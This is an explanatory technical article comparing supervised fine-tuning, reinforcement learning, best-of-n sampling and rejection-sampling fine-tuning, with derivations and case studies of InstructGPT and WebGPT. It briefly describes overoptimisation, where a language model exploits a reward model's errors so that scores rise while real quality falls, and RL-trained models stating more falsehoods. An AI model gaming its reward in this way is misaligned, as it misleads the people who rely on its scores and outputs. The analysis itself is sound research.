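# How much of a language model's post-training gain comes from reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or best-of-n sampling

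## The training methods and how their contributions can be separated

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further on much less data so that it follows instructions, answers helpfully or solves math problems correctly. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers. It often continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

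A language model is usually far more useful after post-training, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from RL. RL starts from a model that has already been trained on examples. It also needs a source of scores, which a developer can use without RL, for instance by sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest score. Separating the contributions requires knowing what each method needs and what it does to the model.

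### Pretraining and demonstrations

Pretraining minimises the average of −log π(next token | preceding text) over the corpus, where π is the probability the model assigns. The resulting model predicts what people write, which differs from what a user wants. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this gap an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. They add that training directly on the user's goal is often impossible because goals such as a funny reply can't be written as a formula.

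SFT gets round this by imitation. Its data are demonstrations, prompts x each paired with a good answer y. A person may write the answer, though Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, describes answers from strong existing models as the dominant source now. The loss is the pretraining loss on different text:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y | x)], averaged over the demonstrations (x, y)

Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model trains only on producing the response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. The model also trains on text it didn't write, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts the demonstrations never covered, where further errors compound.

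### Preference labels and rewards

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference label records such a choice. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the SFT model produces two answers to a prompt and a labeller marks one as preferred (y_w) over the other (y_l). Developers then train a reward model on many such labels, so that it gives any answer a score r(x, y). It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

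P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this model, labellers choose an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time and one with a two-point lead 88% of the time. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labels. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

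Some tasks need no labels, because a program can compare the answer with a known correct one. The score it returns, usually 1 or 0, is a verifiable reward. A reward model's score is instead a proxy for what people want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) warn in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model under optimisation can exploit the proxy's errors. Past some point, the score may keep rising while quality as judged by people falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a risk for every method that relies on the score, not only RL.

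### Selecting answers, and training on the selection

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward. The system draws n answers from the model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The weights do not change, so there is no training objective, but the procedure still produces a distribution over answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this distribution for the case where no two answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

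Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the same selection to produce training data. Developers sample answers from the model, keep the best-scoring or the correct ones, and train on them with the ordinary SFT loss. (RFT sometimes stands for reinforcement fine-tuning instead, which is RL.) Lambert notes that keeping the top answers overall, rather than the top answer for each prompt, can tilt the data toward easy prompts.

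### The objective of reinforcement learning

RL tunes the model to raise the expected reward of its own samples. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In its usual form the objective has two terms:

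maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which RL starts. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] with y drawn from π, measures how far π's distribution over answers has moved from that of π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect and the search is exhaustive. Rafailov and colleagues give a more practical reason for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on.

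With the penalty, the objective has a known optimum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it neatly. Substituting the definition of π* turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π*. So KL-regularised RL aims at a fixed target, the old distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential in its reward. The rest of the work lies in getting there.

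### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the usual vehicle in early RLHF work. It samples answers from the current version of the model (on-policy data) and estimates for each token an advantage Â, meaning how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a second learned network, the value function. PPO then maximises

E[min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)]

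where ρ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. The clipping, in the account of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to push ρ outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and so keeps any single update from going too far.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function, which substantially reduces the resources needed for training. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every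 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Because each advantage depends on comparison within the group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

RL is closer to SFT than these formulas make it look. Jiang and colleagues compare the two gradients. SFT moves the weights along ∇ log π(y | x) for each answer in a dataset, while the simplest form of RL moves them along r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) for each answer the model has just sampled. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the RL update is SFT on the model's own correct answers, which is RFT with new samples at every step. So GRPO mostly adds constant resampling and a negative weight on failures to RFT.

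Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. By rewriting the reward in terms of the optimal model, Rafailov and colleagues arrive at a classification loss on the preference pairs themselves:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The DPO loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected answer. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and KL-regularised RL have the same optimum.

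### Three answers, one reward

A small example shows what the methods have in common. The reference model gives answer A, B or C to a prompt, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The answers' rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

Best-of-4 returns A only when all four draws are A, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.240. It returns C when at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185. Otherwise it returns B, with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴ = 0.574. For the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1, we multiply each answer's starting probability by e raised to its reward, which gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. Dividing each by their sum, 1.749, gives the last column of the table.

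| | Reward | Reference model | Best-of-4 | KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.700 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.574 | 0.389 |
| C | 2 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Mean reward | | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| KL from the reference | | 0 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Both columns show reweightings of the same starting distribution, π_ref, by the same reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) groups best-of-n, RLHF and DPO together because each multiplies π_ref by some non-decreasing function of the reward.

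In the table, best-of-4 has the higher mean reward, but it has also moved nearly twice as far from the reference as the KL-regularised optimum. The usual formula for that distance, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 for best-of-4, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Lowering β to 0.763 moves the KL-regularised optimum exactly as far as best-of-4. Its probabilities become 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and its mean reward rises to 0.99, compared with 0.95 for best-of-4.

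Even that does not settle which method is better. Another common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer a model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. Here the comparison is the reference model, the answer with the higher reward wins, and a tie counts as half a win. Best-of-4 then has a win rate of 73.9%, and the KL-regularised optimum at the same distance has one of 72.6%. This reversal is expected in theory. The KL-regularised objective maximises mean reward for a given distance, whereas Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate available at its distance, assuming there are so many possible answers that ties hardly occur. Reporting only one of the two measures therefore favours one of the methods.

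Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the reference model on best-of-4 picks. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of its training data. With unlimited picks and a flexible enough network, the tuned model therefore gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.240, 0.574 and 0.185 when sampled only once. The developer needs four draws per prompt only during training, not at every query. *BOND* (2024) develops a training method with this aim.

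*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of RFT makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the starting model. Repeating the process improves it further. Best-of-4 from the tuned model is the same as best-of-16 from the original, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.003, 0.437 and 0.560. In the ideal case, enough rounds of RFT will move the model as far toward C as any RL run.

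The ideal case favors RFT, though. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its best-of-n answers, it improved only marginally over the reference model. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards every answer except the best. Their own alternative trains on both the best and the worst of the n answers. Whether the ideal equivalence holds with finite data has to be tested by experiment, and much of the case for RL depends on the result.

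In the example, an answer D that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero under best-of-n, RFT and RL, because each multiplies the reference model's existing probabilities. But SFT can train the model on D directly if a demonstration contains it. Experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) are consistent with this limit. The open model Qwen2-7B started with 3.5% of its probability on the target answer, and RL succeeded after a delay. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B started with 0.3%, and RL largely failed. The models also differ in size, so this pair alone does not isolate the cause. However, RL also failed on a fine-tuned variant of Qwen2-1.5B that started at 0.0%.

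### What "RL added quality" can mean

Whether the RL step added quality depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the example, which uses the same model and reward throughout, the RL model at β = 1 has a mean reward of 0.81. That is 0.46 higher than SFT alone (0.35) but 0.13 lower than SFT plus best-of-4 (0.95). It is also 0.13 lower than ideal RFT on the best-of-4 picks, and equal to ideal DPO with the same β.

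Comparing an RL model with one trained by SFT alone is the most common practice, but it is the least informative about RL. Only the RL model was trained with a reward, so the gap between the two measures the combined effect of the information in the preference labels (or the answer key) and the algorithm that uses it. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to stop after SFT, but it cannot show that RL was the best next step.

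Comparing an RL model with SFT plus best-of-n applies the same reward to both. If they perform equally well, RL has found only answers that the SFT model could already produce and the reward model could already pick out. RL has moved compute from inference to training, since one sample now matches the best of n. Gui and colleagues call the comparison "not fully fair" because best-of-n needs n samples for each answer. That is a fair objection about compute, but the comparison is still informative about where the quality comes from.

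This objection does not apply to RFT, because the RFT model also answers in a single sample. Comparing RL with RFT comes closest to isolating the effect of the RL algorithm, provided both methods draw the same number of samples from the same model. A single round of RFT does not meet the second condition, because it draws all its samples from the starting model, while an RL run keeps drawing new ones from the model as it is updated. If RL then scores higher, the cause may be the algorithm's use of failed samples or only the fresher data, and several rounds of RFT are needed to begin to separate the two.

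DPO uses the same preference labels as RLHF but updates the model on them directly, without a reward model. PPO uses a reward model to score new answers to new prompts, while DPO trains only on the pairs in the dataset. A performance gap between the two therefore combines the effects of the loss function, on-policy data and extra prompts.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, which helps with all four rivals. Two methods can differ because they have different targets, as best-of-4 and RL at β = 1 do, or because one gets closer to its target with the data and compute available. Only the second kind of advantage comes from the algorithm itself, because the first would change with a different β or n.

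### What each method consumes

The methods need different resources. The table lists what each one needs in addition to its starting model, which is the pretrained model for SFT and the SFT model for the other methods.

| Method | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Prompts | Samples in training | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One or more per prompt | None | Those of the demonstrations | None | Passes over a fixed dataset | One answer per query |
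| Best-of-n | None | For the reward model; none with a verifiable reward | None beyond the reward model's | None | The reward model only | n answers and n scores per query |
| RFT | None | As for best-of-n | A set to sample from | Many per prompt, once per round | Sampling, scoring, then SFT on the kept answers | One answer per query |
| PPO | None | As for best-of-n | A set to sample from | New ones throughout | Sampling, scoring and updates to the model and the value function | One answer per query |
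| GRPO | None | As for best-of-n | A set to sample from | A group per prompt, new ones throughout | As PPO, without the value function | One answer per query |
| DPO | None | Used directly | Those of the labelled pairs | None; the pairs already exist | Passes over fixed pairs, with the reference model alongside | One answer per query |

A comparison that leaves one of these columns unequal can credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the extra resource. For example, a developer might train one model on 10,000 demonstrations, and a second on the same demonstrations followed by PPO against a reward model trained on 30,000 preference labels. If the second model performs better, the cause could be PPO, or the 30,000 additional human judgements could have helped however they were used. The developer can't tell which from this result, or from repeating the experiment with a larger model.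 To separate the two explanations, the developer needs a third model that uses the same labels through best-of-n, RFT or DPO.

A comparison of training methods cannot equalise everything at once. For example, *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with RFT on a synthetic counting task. In one pair of runs, both methods had the same 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, the same answer-checking program and 19,200 sampled answers. GRPO used all of those answers, but RFT could use only 7,961 because it discards wrong answers and duplicates. RFT went over its answers several times, training on 15.9 million tokens in 1,992 optimiser steps, while GRPO trained on 23.0 million tokens in 300 steps. On easy prompts, where more answers were correct, RFT trained on more tokens than GRPO (47.2 million versus 12.4 million).

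Chaudhry deliberately left the tokens and steps unequal, reasoning that learning from failures is part of what defines GRPO. That seems right, because training RFT and GRPO on the same tokens would mean removing the feature being tested. So a study can correctly claim that two methods used the same data even if they did not use the same compute.

Comparisons of training methods should report tuning effort separately, but few report it at all. A method that gets fifty trial runs will tend to beat one that gets a single run with default settings. Chaudhry used 27 tuning runs for RFT and a single borrowed recipe for GRPO, so that no one could attribute a GRPO win to a poorly tuned baseline.

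Human labour and computing time are even harder to measure in the same unit. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that training compute figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels. A demonstration takes a person longer than a preference label, and a preference label costs more than a call to an answer-checking program. Comparing methods at equal compute can therefore hide a large difference in human work, and methods matched on number of labels may still use very different amounts of compute.

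## What PPO added to demonstrations in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best-known evidence that RL improves a language model beyond what demonstrations can do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced the InstructGPT models as the new default on its API. In the experiments behind the announcement, human evaluators clearly preferred the PPO models' answers to the SFT models' answers. But this compares RL with SFT alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from PPO itself.

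### The pipeline and its data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three stages of training that OpenAI applied to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the demonstrations, rank the models' answers and judge the results.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From API customers | Human input |
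|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers per prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise choices and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the second stage produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference labels before OpenAI dropped the ties. OpenAI trained one 6-billion-parameter reward model on these labels and used it for PPO at all three model sizes, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

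In the third stage, PPO sampled 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.02. Human ratings were poor when OpenAI tried a β of 0, as expected from overoptimisation, and also when it tried a β of 2.

OpenAI trained one version of the RL model with PPO alone. A second version, PPO-ptx, also trained on pretraining text during the RL stage, to stop the model losing skills it had learned in pretraining. "InstructGPT" normally refers to PPO-ptx.

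### How OpenAI chose the SFT baseline

OpenAI compared PPO with a well-tuned SFT baseline, which matters because a weak one would make any RL method look good. It trained the SFT models for 16 epochs (passes over the demonstrations). Their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is usually the signal to stop, but OpenAI continued because more epochs improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. It tried seven learning rates at the two smaller model sizes and five at the largest, then chose the final SFT models by their reward-model score.

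This choice also gave SFT some indirect benefit from the preference labels. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score is like best-of-n sampling, except that the developer selects among versions of the model rather than among answers. This is a much weaker use of the labels than training against them, but it makes PPO's win hard to attribute to a poorly trained SFT baseline.

However, OpenAI started PPO from separate models rather than from this baseline. It trained them for two epochs on the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The gap between SFT and PPO therefore includes any difference between the starting models as well as the effect of RL. This probably matters little, since OpenAI found that PPO's results were not very sensitive to the choice of starting model.

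The selection of the final models matters more, and it gave PPO a small advantage. OpenAI picked the PPO checkpoints with the highest human ratings but picked the SFT checkpoints by reward-model score, which is only a proxy for those ratings.

### What the labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, then SFT, then PPO. At the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to SFT 73.4 ± 2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of about one point. Adding pretraining text to the RL stage made little difference to labellers' preferences, so it doesn't explain why they preferred InstructGPT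 to SFT.

In OpenAI's more famous results, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. These results show that post-training as a whole was very effective, but they do not isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations either.

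InstructGPT won 71 ± 4% of comparisons against GPT-3 prompted with worked examples. This is a little odd, because it won at least as often against SFT, which ranks above prompted GPT-3 in the main test. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be noise. It may also mean that SFT was not far ahead of a good prompt. The team chose the prompt carefully. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score.

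The same contractors ranked the training answers and judged the final ones, so the 73.4% could partly reflect PPO learning their personal tastes. OpenAI checked this with a second group of contractors from the same vendors who had produced no training data and had not taken the first group's screening test. The second group's preferences among the models were similar to the first group's.

OpenAI also divided its training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the fifth group. The reward model had therefore learned preferences that similar workers share, but this result does not show whether a developer needs PPO to use those preferences.

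### Where SFT did better

The SFT model, trained on demonstrations alone, made up facts less often than InstructGPT. For tasks such as summarising a supplied text, labellers recorded whether an answer contained information that was not in the source. In the results OpenAI published with its announcement, GPT-3 did this in 41.4% of answers, SFT in 7.8% and InstructGPT in 17.2%. (The paper's text gives 21% for InstructGPT and no figure for SFT.) So InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 did not come from RL.

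OpenAI did not test why, but its data suggest two explanations. One is that the demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by labellers and 88 for customers' prompts. A model that imitates short answers has fewer opportunities to invent something. In a separate toxicity test, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and OpenAI suspected that it was giving very short or degenerate answers.

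The other possible explanation is that the reward favoured helpfulness over truthfulness. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. PPO may therefore have taught the model to write fuller but less accurate answers. If so, RL worked as intended on a reward that differed from the final test. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found that the usual sequence of SFT and RL often makes models state more false facts, and that both steps contribute.

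Labellers also judged whether answers were appropriate for a customer assistant, and RL contributed little on this measure. The announcement's figures are 81.1% for GPT-3, 88.0% for SFT and 90.2% for InstructGPT, so SFT alone achieved about three-quarters of the total gain. OpenAI also reports that InstructGPT follows explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 does. This is another comparison with GPT-3, so it does not show what PPO added to SFT. InstructGPT still had trouble with prompts that contained several constraints.

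Results on automatic benchmarks are mixed. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the next three test whether they can answer questions about a passage. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, answers both true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
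| QuAC, F1 score | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| SQuADv2, F1 score | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, F1 score | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU score | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On TruthfulQA, SFT barely improved on GPT-3, and nearly all of the gain appeared with PPO. However, the automatic metrics overstated that gain, according to the paper's acknowledgements, and human evaluation showed significant but small improvements over GPT-3.

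On the other four benchmarks, PPO alone did much worse than SFT. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL coefficient to 100 times its usual value did not fix such losses. Mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the losses, but SFT still did better on QuAC and DROP. A developer who wanted a reading-comprehension system would have had little reason to run PPO. But about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

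### Labels, prompts and compute

The 73.4% win rate is solid evidence that labellers preferred the PPO model, but much weaker evidence that the PPO algorithm itself was the reason, because the PPO model had several other advantages over the SFT model.

The most important difference between PPO and SFT in InstructGPT is that PPO had the benefit of preference labels. Its reward model was trained on rankings of responses to 33,207 prompts. SFT used those rankings only to choose a checkpoint. AlpacaFarm later removed this difference by giving every method the same labels.

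The SFT and PPO stages also used different prompts. Labellers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, and OpenAI produced several training examples from some of them by varying the worked examples they contained. All the PPO prompts came from customers, and the test used customers' prompts too. SFT prompts averaged 408 tokens, compared with 166 for PPO prompts and 115 for test prompts. PPO therefore trained the model on far more requests like those in the test than SFT did.

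OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tasks into instructions. Against the ordinary SFT model, the FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. The SFT model was trained on far fewer examples, yet it beat them about as decisively as InstructGPT beat the SFT model. Since none of these three models was trained with RL, better-suited examples alone can produce a gap as large as the one between SFT and PPO, which makes the difference in prompts hard to dismiss.

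Training compute was also unequal. The largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the largest PPO-ptx model took 60, about twelve times as much. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Much of the PPO-ptx compute went to the extra pretraining text, which doubled the training time of the RL stage.

Compute is probably the least serious of these differences. The SFT models had already made 16 passes over their demonstrations, and more passes over the same 12,725 examples would be unlikely to close the gap. SFT and PPO each used a tiny fraction of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute that went into pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI describes the whole procedure as mostly unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had.

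The paper reports no best-of-n or RFT comparison, so it doesn't show how much of PPO's gain came from the preference labels and how much from the algorithm. Either comparison would have been easy to set up because OpenAI already had an SFT model and a reward model. It also had four to nine ranked answers to each of 33,207 prompts, so it could have fine-tuned on the top-ranked answers without collecting new labels. The paper's open questions include expert iteration, which is close to repeated RFT, and simpler imitation of a subset of the comparison data.

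The missing comparison matters because best-of-n sampling from the SFT model could plausibly have matched InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate, as a rough calculation shows. If the reward model always agreed with the judges, the best of n SFT answers would beat another single SFT answer with probability n / (n + 1), since each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-3 would then win 75% of the time, slightly more than InstructGPT did. The real reward model predicted only about 70% of labellers' choices, so matching InstructGPT would have taken more samples, and perhaps no number would have been enough.

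### The text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 episode

Doubts about RL's role grew when people learned that OpenAI had not used PPO for some of its best-known instruction-following models. Many had assumed that text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered through its API in 2022, was trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected the mistake. Its author had previously blamed RLHF for the model's odd behaviour, including its tendency to give a narrow range of answers, and had discussed this with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting.

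In a footnote to its January announcement, OpenAI explained that the InstructGPT models on its API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI later described this method, which it called FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. This is essentially RFT, with people scoring the answers instead of a reward model.

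So people had been crediting RL with the abilities of a model whose own training included no RL step, and it was reasonable to become more sceptical of RL. OpenAI had reported that PPO clearly beat SFT, yet it chose a method much closer to SFT for the model it offered customers. That suggests fine-tuning on highly rated answers worked well, though OpenAI may also have chosen it for reasons such as cost or reliability.

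However, text-davinci-002 may have been trained on answers written by PPO models, which weakens the case against RL. When asked which models had written the top-rated answers, Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on the InstructGPT paper, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of those were PPO models, text-davinci-002 learned by imitation what an earlier model had learned by RL, and its quality is partly due to RL.

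OpenAI then released text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained the older model on demonstrations and highly scored samples, and the newer one to maximise a reward model's score. (Scale had supplied some of OpenAI's labellers, so it was not neutral.) The two models appear to offer the comparison between RFT and PPO that the InstructGPT paper lacks.

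The FeedME and PPO models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the training method. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so even two models trained with the same method might have learned from different data. The newer model may have had more or better human feedback, or different pretraining. It is also unclear from OpenAI's description whether its PPO run began from a model already trained with FeedME. If it did, the difference between the two models would show what PPO adds after FeedME, not which method works better from the same starting point.

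Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed comparing the original GPT-3 with its two successors to see what each method had changed. One pointed out that the results would be hard to interpret without knowing the training data, and that a proper test would require training several models with different methods on data the experimenters know.

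## Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning in WebGPT

A few weeks before announcing InstructGPT, OpenAI published a comparison of RL and best-of-n sampling that the InstructGPT paper lacks, though for a different task. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They then used the same reward model both to train the model further with PPO and to pick the best of 64 answers from the model before PPO. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the pre-PPO model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answers to the pre-PPO model's 58% of the time. Best-of-64 changes no weights, so most of the improvement available from the reward model did not require RL.

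### The browsing task and its training data

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and need answers about a paragraph long. At each step the model receives a text summary that includes the question and part of the current web page. It responds with a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The environment saves each quoted passage as a reference. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes an answer based on its references, which labellers can use to check the facts.

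GPT-3 could not use the command format, so contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations with the same browser. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce their commands and answers. Nakano and colleagues call the result a behaviour-cloned model, which is another name for an SFT model. Labellers also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same question. OpenAI trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these, starting from the behaviour-cloned model's weights.

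The RL model also started from the cloned model. It was trained with PPO on the reward model's score for each finished answer, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the cloned model. For best-of-n, the cloned model made 4, 16 or 64 separate attempts at a question, each with its own searches, and the answer with the highest reward model score was kept. A third setup applied best-of-n to the RL model.

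### What each arm gained

The preference rates above are for models with 175 billion parameters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, best-of-64's 68% corresponds to a lead of 0.75 reward points over the cloned model and PPO's 58% to a lead of 0.32, so PPO achieved a little over two-fifths of best-of-64's gain. Combining the methods, by having the reward model choose among several answers from the RL-trained model, "fails to offer much benefit" over best-of-n alone, in the paper's words.

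Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons why best-of-n did better:

- It uses more compute at inference time, and many attempts may help for that reason alone.
- Web searches are unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model visits many more sites, and the reward model judges what it found afterwards.
- Most of the reward model's training answers came from cloned models and best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable on the RL model's answers.
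- PPO needs hyperparameter tuning and best-of-n does not.

The second reason is specific to browsing and would matter less for a chatbot that answers from memory. OpenAI could have reduced the third by collecting more comparisons of RL answers. Because of the fourth, 58% is the result of one PPO set-up rather than an upper limit for RL. Human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so OpenAI used them sparingly and compared only a couple of stopping points for the largest RL model.

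The WebGPT paper offers two explanations for the weak result of combining RL with best-of-64. Both methods optimise the same reward model, so best-of-64 may mostly exploit errors that RL has already exploited. RL also makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-64 with less to choose from.

Tuning the baseline mattered, as it did for InstructGPT. OpenAI used human evaluations and reward-model scores to choose the cloned model's number of epochs and sampling temperature. This tuning alone closed much of the gap OpenAI had first seen between cloning and RL.

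The 68% win rate is also far below what best-of-64 would achieve with a perfect scorer. Best-of-n would then win n / (n + 1) of comparisons, which is 98.5% for best-of-64 and 67% for best-of-2. The reward model's errors and disagreement among labellers therefore made 64 samples about as useful as two perfectly scored ones. This makes it less certain that best-of-n could have matched InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over SFT, although the tasks and reward models differ.

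### How far best-of-n moves from the starting model

To compare the two methods at the same distance from the starting model, researchers need the KL divergence of best-of-n. It has a short derivation. For a given prompt, let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. If ties never occur, the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

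KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average of log u is −1/n. This gives the standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.93 at n = 1,024, the largest n in AlpacaFarm. Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats.

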